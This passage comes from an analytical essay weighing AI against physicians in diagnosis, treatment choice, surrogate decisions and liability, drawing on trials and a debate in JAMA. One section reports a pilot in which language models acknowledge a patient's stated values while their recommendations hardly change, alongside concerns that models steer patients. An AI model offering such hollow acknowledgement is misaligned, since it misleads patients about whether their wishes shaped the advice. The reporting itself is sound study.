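Emanuel gave the simplest version of the argument in an interview (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). If AI is right 99.9% of the time and doctors correct it, he said, "they can also introduce errors". The better the AI is, the more likely a correction is to be a mistake.

Suppose a machine diagnoses 1,000 patients and a doctor reviews every answer, changing the ones she disagrees with. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that she puts right, and *f* the share of its right answers that she spoils. Her review raises accuracy only if

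c × (1 − a) > f × a, or equivalently c / f > a / (1 − a)

Take a fairly good reviewer, who puts right half of the machine's errors and spoils only 5% of its correct answers.

| Per 1,000 patients | Machine right 90% of the time | Machine right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's wrong answers | 100 | 10 |
| Errors she corrects | 50 | 5 |
| Machine's right answers | 900 | 990 |
| Errors she introduces | 45 | about 50 |
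| Accuracy after her review | 90.5% | about 94.5% |

If the clinician corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones at the same rates with both machines, she raises the first machine's accuracy by half a percentage point and lowers the second's by about four and a half. To improve on the first machine, which is right 90% of the time, she has to be more than 9 times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one. The ratio has to exceed 99 for the second machine, which is right 99% of the time, and 999 for a machine that is right 99.9% of the time.

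All this assumes that the doctor overrides the machine just as often when it improves, but she doesn't have to. Suppose she is judging whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, is right 80% of the time on her own, and makes errors unrelated to the machine's. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. She is right in 31% of disagreements with a machine that is right 90% of the time, but in only 4% with one that is right 99% of the time. If she knew this, she would defer to either machine unless she had a particular reason not to, such as a detail of the patient's history that the machine had not seen. Such overrides would be rare and mostly right.

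The sums also give every error the same weight. If the five errors she corrects are missed cases of sepsis and the fifty she introduces are unnecessary blood tests, her review is worth having even though it lowers accuracy. A hospital therefore needs to know which errors she corrects as well as how many.

Few studies report how doctors behave when a machine disagrees with them. One exception is *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which describes a trial in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. A language model raised a red alert when it classed something the clinician had recorded as incorrect or harmful. Experts who reviewed 1,000 such alerts rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573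 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284. These clinicians had already written down a plan, which may have made them more reluctant to follow the advice, but they were evidently poor at judging when to depart from good advice.

Doctors also make the opposite mistake. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians who had made a correct diagnosis on their own sometimes switched to the machine's wrong one. Each such switch lowers *c* in the formula, because the doctor could have corrected the machine's error but didn't.

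### Trials of doctors with language models

Assigning tasks by measured performance requires studies that test clinicians alone, AI alone and both together, and few such studies exist. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature Medicine*, appeared with a table of eight recent comparisons of physicians and AI. Only three have scores for all three arrangements.

| What the physicians did | Clinicians without the AI | Clinicians with the AI | AI alone |
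|---|---|---|---|
| 50 physicians diagnosed up to six written cases, with or without GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| 92 physicians decided how to manage five written cases, with or without GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| 20 internists listed possible diagnoses for 302 published puzzle cases, with or without a Google model | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The first two rows are scores on a marking scheme, and the third is the percentage of cases in which the first ten suggestions included the correct disease. The 44.4% figure is for internists who could use a search engine.

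The first trial, led by Ethan Goh, started much of the argument. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians (26 attending physicians and 24 residents) each had an hour and were scored on their diagnoses, the findings they cited for and against each one, and their next steps. Physicians with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and those without it took 565, a difference that could be due to chance. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that the plausible effects of access to GPT-4 range from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. The comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory and involved only six cases, but a 16-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

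In the management trial, physicians decided what to do for the patient. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points after adjustment, and they spent about two more minutes on each case. Here, physicians with GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-4 alone.

Goh and colleagues suspected that the physicians in the first trial lacked skill in prompting the model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues followed this up with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on a diagnosis. Some physicians got the AI's opinion first, and others used it as a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources. Better design therefore seems to recover much of the benefit lost in the first trial, but the collaboration again showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

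The pattern held with a newer model. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built their test from 100 real messages in which a generalist had asked a specialist for advice, so the cases kept some of the gaps and distractions of ordinary records. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how far each would help or harm the patient. Then 101 American generalists each wrote management plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans. Generalists who used it did better still, though they chose to use it and may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even they scored below leading models working alone.

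The transcripts suggest why. Physicians exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with the model per case and often left out its good suggestions. Wu and colleagues calculate that plans including those suggestions would have outperformed both the physicians and the AI, since each had proposed appropriate actions that the other missed. This is the best evidence against the claim that a doctor can only make the results worse. But the calculation adds the model's good suggestions with hindsight, while a doctor at work has to tell them from the bad ones. The result is therefore an upper limit on what a team could achieve, and no trial shows a team reaching it.

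Their results for "AI alone" also varied widely between systems. Following the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in as few as 2.9% of cases or as many as 24.6%, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than four-fifths of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test the patient needed. Review may be least likely to catch these errors, because a doctor reading a sensible plan won't easily notice what is missing from it. A hospital that assigns tasks by performance has to test the particular product it means to buy, and test again when the maker replaces it.

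At least one trial contradicts the pattern. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed three written cases of joint and connective tissue disease. Those with ChatGPT-4o listed the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without it. They also did better than the model alone, even though medical students are among the weakest diagnosticians who could be paired with it. Three cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

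### Whole cases to one party

The trials show that teams often fall short, but not why. To find out, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. They varied what each radiologist could see: the image alone, the image with an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the image with the patient's clinical history, or all of these. The AI had learned from about 250,000 X-rays but had no access to the histories. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference diagnoses, because most chest diseases have no definitive test.

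The AI's estimates were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw these estimates, they moved their own towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the AI's estimates improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident. Clinical histories did improve diagnosis, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

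Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own, and they treated the two estimates as independent, although both came largely from the same image. For example, suppose a disease is as likely as not before anyone looks, and a radiologist and the AI each put it at 70% after looking. If these were independent evidence, the odds of 7 to 3 would multiply to 49 to 9, or 84%. If both were responding to the same faint shadow, the right answer would still be close to 70%. According to the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight reduces the benefit of its help, but diagnosis would still improve. Double counting can make a radiologist's diagnosis worse than it would have been without the AI's estimate.

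They then worked out the best way to divide the cases, given these mistakes and the cost of a radiologist's time. The software would analyze each X-ray first, and its estimate would determine where the case went. Most cases would go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who never saw the estimate, and few would go to a radiologist with AI help. This rule is more refined than choosing one option for the whole task. A radiologist may be worse on average but still better on the X-rays for which the software's estimate is uncertain, particularly when the patient's history matters.

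However, the division of cases still depends on psychology, specifically on how radiologists reason. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it would be best to send many more patients to a radiologist with AI help if radiologists learned to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment properly. The division also depends on what the software lacks, since an AI that could read the patient's history too would take some of the cases that now go to people.

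### Curated facts

Robert Wachter accepts much of the *JAMA* argument. "Given a curated set of facts," he wrote in his first reply, AI will often outperform doctors, who may sometimes get in the way. But he objects that patients don't arrive with curated facts, so someone has to find out what matters, which has already been done in a written case.

A written case about the young woman with herpes simplex would include the facts that revealed her diagnosis, whereas her real record would probably have said "recurrent shingles". A passage on Vinay Prasad's blog describes the same problem in medical records generally, where a diagnosis pasted in ten years ago turns up in every later note. The writer had seen one patient listed as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. The passage also cites an experiment in which researchers planted a single false detail in clinical material, and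 leading models repeated or elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of their answers.

Wachter's main evidence is a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, in which language models diagnosed well from written cases but substantially worse when laypeople described the same cases to them. Wachter argues that patients usually don't know which details are important, so a physician has to draw them out.

Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, then published a closing reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler in his newsletter. They reply that the Oxford participants were describing illnesses they had read about, not their own. One participant read that the patient had the worst headache of their life, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, but told the AI it was a "bad headache". They argue that someone who really had that headache would have told the AI it was the worst of their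 life.

They also cite a study of Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a language model trained to conduct medical consultations. In 159 simulated consultations, actors playing patients exchanged typed messages with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care physicians. Specialists then rated how well each had elicited the patient's history.

| Part of the history | Favourable ratings, AMIE | Favourable ratings, physicians |
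|---|---|---|
| The patient's complaint | 97% | 50% |
| Symptoms elsewhere in the body | 88% | 35% |
| Past illnesses | 85% | 50% |
| Family history | 50% | 21% |
| Medicines | 68% | 45% |

These differences are large, and they refute the idea that only a person can take a history. They are weaker evidence of how AI would do with real patients, because the physicians were not used to consulting by typed chat and the actors were describing illnesses they didn't have. Emanuel and Baker-Butler make the second objection to the Oxford study too. The two results are compatible if the quality of a history depends mostly on who asks the questions. AMIE's developers trained it to ask, whereas the Oxford participants had to decide for themselves what to mention.

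The strongest evidence in the reply is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits. The patient first had a structured online chat with an AI, which recommended treatment. A physician who could see the recommendations then saw the patient and made the final decisions. The AI's recommendations were better than the physicians'. No one had prepared the facts for the AI, so Emanuel and Baker-Butler consider Wachter's objection refuted.

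The study substantially weakens the objection, but less broadly than they suggest. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, an article in the physician-written newsletter Sensible Medicine, lists its limits. The visits were to a virtual urgent care service, for simple complaints that were mainly respiratory and urinary. The AI gave no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low, and the physicians who judged the recommendations knew which came from the AI. Doctors also may not have read the recommendations available to them. The study does support a division like the one Agarwal and colleagues propose, in which the software handles simple cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to physicians.

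Wachter now agrees that AI will eventually learn to extract an accurate summary of a patient's problem from a messy real case. His remaining disagreement is about the rest of a doctor's work. He compares doctors with hotel doormen. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door finds out afterwards that the doorman did more than open doors. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman never killed anyone, while American doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year and prescribe unsuitable drugs to between 15% and 35% of older people living at home. Those figures are a good reason to use machines, but they mostly describe doctors working without them, so they can't show that a doctor who works with a machine does more harm than good. They also don't resolve the doorman problem, which is that a trial can only compare the contributions its designers thought to measure.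 Some of what doctors contribute, such as taking responsibility for a decision, may not be a kind of accuracy.

### Better notes and the same outcomes

Even the contributions that researchers measure may be the wrong ones. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician who also worked on the NOHARM study, explains in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that during decades of attempts to improve hospitals, managers measured processes that seemed likely to help patients, such as following a guideline, and found that better scores did not always mean better care. He warns that AI research may repeat this mistake, because most of the studies that favour AI score a single step, such as choosing a test, often with simulated patients.

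His example is the Kenyan trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who practise after a three-year diploma, to work with or without the language model, and enrolled 9,691 patients. In a sample of 2,000 visits, officers with the AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the AI and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not.

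Ranji reads this as a process that improved while the outcome stayed the same. Agweyu and colleagues are more cautious. After they adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would be a useful gain if it were real, since the failure rate is about 20 per 1,000. The trial therefore shows that better notes did not bring a large benefit, but they may have brought a modest one. The AI treated no patients alone, so the trial can't test the *JAMA* claim.

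Emanuel agrees that AI needs trials in real clinics, and blames their scarcity on unsettled rules about regulation, liability and payment. Even if those rules were settled, outcomes would be hard to measure because deaths and hospital admissions are rare in primary care. Simulations for the Kenyan trial suggested that detecting a modest difference in these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients.

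## The case for keeping value judgements and responsibility with clinicians

Any study that scores doctors against machines needs correct answers to score them by. A diagnosis can usually be checked, even if that takes a biopsy, but there may be no correct answer about what to do next, because the best choice can depend on what the patient cares about. Some doctors would therefore let machines take over diagnosis, whether it needs quick recognition or slow reasoning, and leave clinicians to decide what to do about it. A program could then work through all the possible causes of the woman's fatigue. If it found a borderline thyroid result, her doctor would still decide with her whether to start tablets or test again in three months.

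Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School argued in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026 that value judgements and responsibility should stay with clinicians. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI already matches or exceeds doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But real patients often differ from those studied in trials and described in guidelines. They may have several diseases at once, difficult lives, or goals that the trials didn't measure. Departing from the "technically correct answer" is therefore often good medicine, and if it goes badly, someone has to answer for it. Parsons and Rodman think this must be a clinician, and that she takes real ownership only if she "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome". They expect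 her to weigh the options differently from a system with nothing to lose.

Some treatment decisions have correct answers. In the trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage written cases, the researchers were able to score the plans. A man with shingles near his eye needs antivirals and an eye examination whatever he values. Parsons and Rodman's argument is stronger for preference-sensitive decisions, in which several options are medically reasonable and the best one depends on what the patient values.

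The American Medical Association (AMA) takes a similar position in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework published in August. It lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians: keeping patients' trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in practice, overseeing technology, and advancing the profession. In its account of clinical judgement, AI supplies information and finds patterns, while physicians balance the risks and make decisions that fit each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. The AMA does not try to preserve every task that doctors do now, but it asserts that patients will need physicians for the remaining tasks without showing why. It also represents the people who would lose that work. When Axios asked its chief executive, John Whyte, about the *JAMA* argument for autonomous AI, he replied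 that medicine is "an art" and that performing a diagnostic test isn't practising it.

### Two men with the same cancer

Data from the British ProtecT trial illustrate a preference-sensitive decision, the choice of treatment for prostate cancer that has not spread. The trial randomly assigned 1,643 men aged 50 to 69 to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring, which meant regular blood tests and treatment if the cancer seemed to be progressing. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) covers the course of the disease, and *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues) covers the side effects the men reported.

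| Out of every 100 men | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer (median follow-up 15 years) | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Had cancer that spread (same follow-up) | 9.4 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Needed pads for leaking urine, years 7 to 12 | 9–11 | 18–24 | 3–8 |
| Had erections sufficient for intercourse, year 7 | 30 | 18 | 27 |
| Leaked faeces, by year 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The differences in deaths could easily be due to chance, so the choice between monitoring and surgery is a trade-off between the cancer spreading and side effects. Suppose a man rates how bad each harm would be for him and gives spread 100 points. For every 100 men, surgery prevents 4.7 cases of spread, a gain of 470 points. But about 11 more men need pads (using the midpoint of each range), and 12 fewer can have intercourse.

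A 61-year-old man has a sex life that matters a great deal to him and his wife. He scores needing pads at 20 and losing erections at 40. The harms of surgery total 11 × 20 + 12 × 40 = 700 points, which is more than its benefit, so he should choose monitoring. Another man of the same age, with the same scan and biopsy results, lives alone happily and watched his father die of cancer that had spread to the bones. He also scores pads at 20, but losing erections at only 5. For him the harms total 280 points, which is less than the benefit, so he should have surgery. For any man who scores pads at 20, monitoring becomes the better choice once he scores losing erections above about 21.

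The scores are invented, and the sum is crude because it counts a cancer that spreads in year fourteen the same as one that spreads in year three. Radiotherapy adds another trade-off, since it controls spread about as well as surgery and causes little urine leakage, but doubles the risk of leaking faeces. Still, a doctor who gave both men the same advice would be wrong about one of them, even if she had read the biopsy correctly.

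Better evidence can reduce such disagreement. Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, point out that ProtecT relied mainly on blood tests, without modern MRI, and that more than a third of its men had intermediate- or high-risk disease. Doctors monitored a later group of 2,155 men, 90% of whom had the lowest grade of cancer, with scheduled tests and repeat biopsies. The estimated risk of spread within ten years was 1.4%, and the risk of dying of the cancer was 0.1%. If those figures applied to the two men, surgery could gain at most 140 points over the ten years, and both should choose surveillance. Their values could justify different choices only if their cancers were riskier than that.

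The same review gives reason to doubt that clinicians reliably apply their patients' values. Across 349 practices, the share of men with low-risk cancer who went on surveillance ranged from 4% to 78%. Patients' values can hardly differ that much between practices. Gaps in the records and differences between patients may explain some of the range, but much of it probably reflects what each practice usually does.

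A urologist who usually operates on prostate cancer may not weigh the risk of urinary leakage against the risk of spread for each patient. His habit already includes that value judgement, and he can apply it as fast as another doctor recognises shingles. Patients also judge quickly. A woman may refuse a feeding tube the moment someone mentions it, because she remembers her mother's. Value judgements therefore occur in both System 1 and System 2 thinking, although Safavi-Naini and colleagues class choices that depend on values as deliberative. A rule that gave all fast judgements to machines would give them some value judgements.

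The case for keeping value judgements with clinicians usually runs together three claims that could each be true without the others:

- Machines cannot find out what a patient values.
- Machines should not weigh those values, even if they know them.
- Only a person can be held responsible for the decision.

### Can a machine find out what a patient values?

Weinstein (2026), a surgeon and former head of an American health system, objects in *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* that AI does not know a patient's goals, fears, obligations or tolerance for risk. But a doctor doesn't know them either until she asks, and a patient who can speak can also answer a machine. Patients who can't speak are a harder case, because somebody has to work out what they would have wanted.

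When patients cannot decide for themselves, a relative usually decides for them. To test how well relatives know patients' wishes, researchers ask patients what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and separately ask the relatives to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-relative pairs and 19,526 paired answers. More than 90% of the situations involved life-sustaining treatment. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a systematic review in which relatives predicted correctly 68% of the time. Relatives chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference. One likely reason, reported in Psychiatric News' *Personal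 Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), is that relatives' own values seem to influence what they recommend.

Even 68% may overstate how well relatives know what patients want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs of patients and relatives on stroke treatments and found 76.5% agreement. In one scenario, relatives correctly predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so a stranger who guessed "yes" every time would have been right 97.5% of the time.

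Doctors don't obviously do better. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in the medical record agreed with patients' preferences for care only 30.2% of the time, even though the patients had stated them. Doctors who have to guess may go wrong by considering what they would want themselves. In *Misconceptions and do-not-resuscitate preferences of healthcare professionals commonly involved in cardiopulmonary resuscitations*, 54.6% of Swiss professionals would refuse resuscitation for themselves, whereas 65.2% of older Swiss people wanted it, according to *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*.

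Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative in 2014, the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey large numbers of people about their circumstances, attitudes and treatment wishes, then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want. Georg Starke and colleagues built the first version to use machine learning, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They trained it on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing, and it predicted whether a person would want resuscitation with up to 70.6% accuracy, better than the participants' own partners did.

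In the same Swiss survey, though not exactly the same sample, 65.2% wanted resuscitation, so always guessing "yes" would have been right about 65% of the time. Machine learning added perhaps five points. The patients' wishes may also rest on a mistake. Only 9.3% of respondents knew that a seventy-year-old whose heart stops outside hospital is very unlikely to survive to go home, and those who knew were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation. A program trained on such answers would predict what badly informed people want. A doctor who talks to the patient in time can explain the odds before asking what he wants.

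Newer proposals use language models. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a model trained further on one person's own writings, records and interviews, though they have not yet finished and tested one. The early evidence on whether language models can learn an individual's preferences is mixed:

- Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, showed GPT-4 a person's answers to 28 choices between cancer treatments. It predicted the other 20 correctly 70.5% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. With only five sample answers it managed 53%.
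- In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same group reached 80.0% on choices between donor kidneys, after showing GPT-4 five earlier choices. In both studies, though, the "patients" were synthetic. The researchers generated them from statistics on real patients' answers, and real people may be less regular.
- *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested language models on choices about who should receive a kidney. Showing them 20 of a person's decisions barely improved their predictions, while a small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82%. The examples contained enough information, but the language models didn't use it.
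- *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models answer personality questionnaires as particular people would. Most stayed close to the average person, with GPT-4 a partial exception, and their low average error hid this.

Machines can also predict a patient's wishes, but so far they have done barely better than people, who do it poorly. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a personalised model is unnecessary if the patient left clear evidence of his wishes and unhelpful if he didn't. This overlooks evidence that is useful but not clear. Earp and colleagues imagine a model that finds an old email from the patient to a man whose father could no longer communicate after a stroke. The patient wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in a state like that. His family could read the email themselves and ignore the prediction.

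### Should a machine weigh those values?

Suppose a program had both prostate patients' exact scores and booked the second man's surgery without asking him. Surgery would be the choice that suits him best, but he could still reasonably complain. Starke and Jox (2024) object to personalised predictors on these grounds in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*. They argue that respect for a patient's autonomy depends on who makes a decision and how, as well as on whether it matches the patient's wishes. Starke nonetheless went on to lead the Swiss study.

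The objection is decisive when the patient can decide for himself. It is much weaker when he is unconscious, because a surrogate must then decide. Earp and colleagues would use the prediction to inform the surrogate. They argue that a family gains from knowing whether a relative in a coma would want treatment, even if nobody can tell them why. Families seem to want to use the prediction this way. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made such decisions supported the idea, but a major theme of the interviews was that the surrogate should determine how the decision is made.

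Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if a predictor became accurate enough, relatives and doctors might feel morally or even legally bound to follow it instead of choosing what they thought best for the patient.

A recommendation can also contain unrequested value judgements. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four language models a cancer case and a chest discomfort case, and had them rate how aggressive their own recommendations were from 1 to 5. When the patient stated no preferences, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. Basu then added a patient statement, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings changed by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Requiring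 GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before it reasoned didn't help.

This is only a pilot, with two cases and self-assigned ratings. It also lacks a standard for how far a recommendation should move, and a doctor should investigate chest discomfort even in a patient who prefers natural remedies. But it shows why a reassuring sentence about the patient's wishes is poor evidence that those wishes affected the advice. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found another built-in preference in language models, which put the equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient in invented dilemmas about rare diseases. Some ethicists would agree with that ranking, but a patient who asks about his own treatment probably assumes that the advice puts him first.

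Doctors' recommendations also contain hidden values, as the 4% to 78% range suggests, and a model's defaults are easier to measure. A group of medical AI experts has proposed labels that would disclose a model's default values, much as food labels list nutrients, and Basu's results could help to fill them in. But a patient can get a second opinion from a doctor with different habits, whereas a single widely used model would lean the same way in every clinic that used it.

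In a preference-sensitive decision the weights belong to the patient, so these arguments are not a reason to reserve the weighing of values for clinicians. Once the patient has supplied the weights, a program can safely do the arithmetic. But most people work out what matters to them while hearing the options explained, and either a doctor or a machine can steer them at that point. Basu quotes a warning from Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that language models might do this inadvertently.

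### Who answers for the decision?

KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026), a physician's opinion piece, argues that because AI cannot hold a licence, carry malpractice insurance or testify in court, responsibility passes to the doctor who clicks "sign", even if she did none of the reasoning. It is right that a program cannot take responsibility, but the person who does need not be the clinician. For the tired woman's blood count, responsibility lies with the manufacturer, the regulator and the laboratory.

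Suppose a clinician must answer for a program's treatment plan for her fortieth patient of the day, but can't check it properly. She is at fault if she accepts a wrong plan, and also if she overrides a right one and the patient is harmed. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors* reports on researchers who call this a "no-win" scenario. One of them, Christopher Myers, compares it to expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying it. The researchers want health care organisations to carry more of the burden by providing training, feedback and internal support. People are also poor at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. By Parsons and Rodman's own test, a doctor who signs without reasoning does not own the decision, so their argument implies that her signature should not be the only safeguard.

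Their claim that a personal stake improves judgement is weaker. The doctor in Djulbegovic's example had a stake, and after one patient bled badly she would treat a suspected clot only if she was almost certain of it. Fear of having to answer for a death can make a doctor careful, but it can also lead her to protect herself in ways that harm her patient.

The alternative is to hold autonomous systems accountable through the institutions that already deal with doctors and medical devices. In August 2026, a US Food and Drug Administration discussion paper considered assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed. A state could go further and license a system for listed tasks, require its maker to carry insurance, and withdraw the licence if errors rose. Makers could pay damages, probably more reliably than individual doctors. The law already holds companies liable for their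 products, so the claim that only a person can be responsible is false in this respect.

Some American doctors oppose shifting responsibility from clinicians to AI, while others worry that nobody has settled who would be liable. The AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), proposed to the association in March, called for model laws to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing or managing care, and to keep state medical boards from licensing AI "providers". Meanwhile, the federal health research agency ARPA-H aims to deploy autonomous agents for heart disease within three years through its ADVOCATE programme. In KevinMD's *Autonomous AI agents could strip the soul from medicine* (2026), the physician Shiv Goel warns of a "liability black hole" when such agents make high-stakes decisions. Axios reports that autonomous care is poised to start in Utah, while the questions of who is liable for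 AI's errors and how to pay for its care remain largely unaddressed.

Licensing and liability would deal better with errors of fact than with misjudged values. An investigator can identify the mistake if a system prescribes ten times the right dose, but there may be no mistake to identify if it steers the first prostate patient into surgery, because the operation was a reasonable treatment and the cancer is gone. His complaint is that nobody asked about his marriage. A regulator could require someone to ask and record the answer before anyone recommends a treatment, and could hold urologists to the same rule.

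## Are machines better at recognition than at deliberation?

The rule of automating recognition assumes that machines are better at recognition than at deliberation, while the proposal to use them as a slow check on the doctor assumes nearly the opposite. Trials and tests can settle part of this disagreement. Researchers have tested recognition programs on real patients for years, but most of the evidence on deliberation comes from written cases and old patient records.

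### Screening for eye disease, breast cancer and polyps

In the trial on diabetic eye disease, a deep-learning program screened 900 people with diabetes, and no specialist reread the images. According to Sánchez, it detected 87.2% of those who had the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't (its specificity). If 200 of every 1,000 people screened had the disease, the program would refer 174 of them and miss 26, and it would also refer 74 people without it. The program automated only the decision about who should see an eye specialist. The results met targets fixed in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration. The trial therefore showed that the program was good enough to use, but not that it was better than an ophthalmologist.

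The Swedish mammography trial, MASAI, involved far more people and gave the machine less authority. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each one. In the other group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read most of them with the program's help, and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists decided whom to recall in both groups, so the program augmented diagnosis. But it automated the choice of how many radiologists read each mammogram, which accounted for most of the 44% cut in reading workload.

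| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one found after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, so it is the best available sign of what the readers missed. The study was designed to show that interval cancers would not become appreciably more common with fewer human readings, and it did. The true rate with AI could plausibly be from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it.

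The extra detection is harder to interpret. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, which are those found between screenings. Most of the extra cancers were therefore ones that a later screening would have found or that would never have troubled the woman. Finding the first kind early may save her life, but finding the second kind leads to an operation she didn't need. Sensitivity counts both as successes, so it would have risen to about 78% even if the rate of interval cancers had not changed. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer at stage T2 or beyond (38 against 48), which is somewhat encouraging. But Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

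In colonoscopy, software augments the doctor's work by marking possible growths on the screen while the doctor steers a camera through the bowel and decides what to remove. Researchers judge the software by the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In Repici's trial of 685 patients, the software raised that share from 40.4% to 54.8%. In Wang's trial of 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. The gain in Repici's trial was mostly in adenomas smaller than a centimetre, many of which would have stayed harmless for years. Neither trial followed patients long enough to count bowel cancers.

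None of these trials compares a machine alone with a doctor alone, so none shows that machines recognise better than people do. They show that programs trained for one kind of picture can screen by themselves in one field and help doctors see more in two others. Sánchez adds that AI has not improved doctors' performance in open-ended diagnostic reasoning. This contrast resembles the one between System 1 and System 2, but it concerns doctors who use AI, not AI alone. In the trial behind the claim about reasoning, GPT-4 working alone scored far above the doctors.

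### Puzzle cases and emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test so far of a machine on deliberative work. One of its senior authors, Adam Rodman, argues that clinicians should keep responsibility for decisions. It reports six experiments on OpenAI's o1 models, mainly the early version o1-preview. These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI has since replaced them with better ones.

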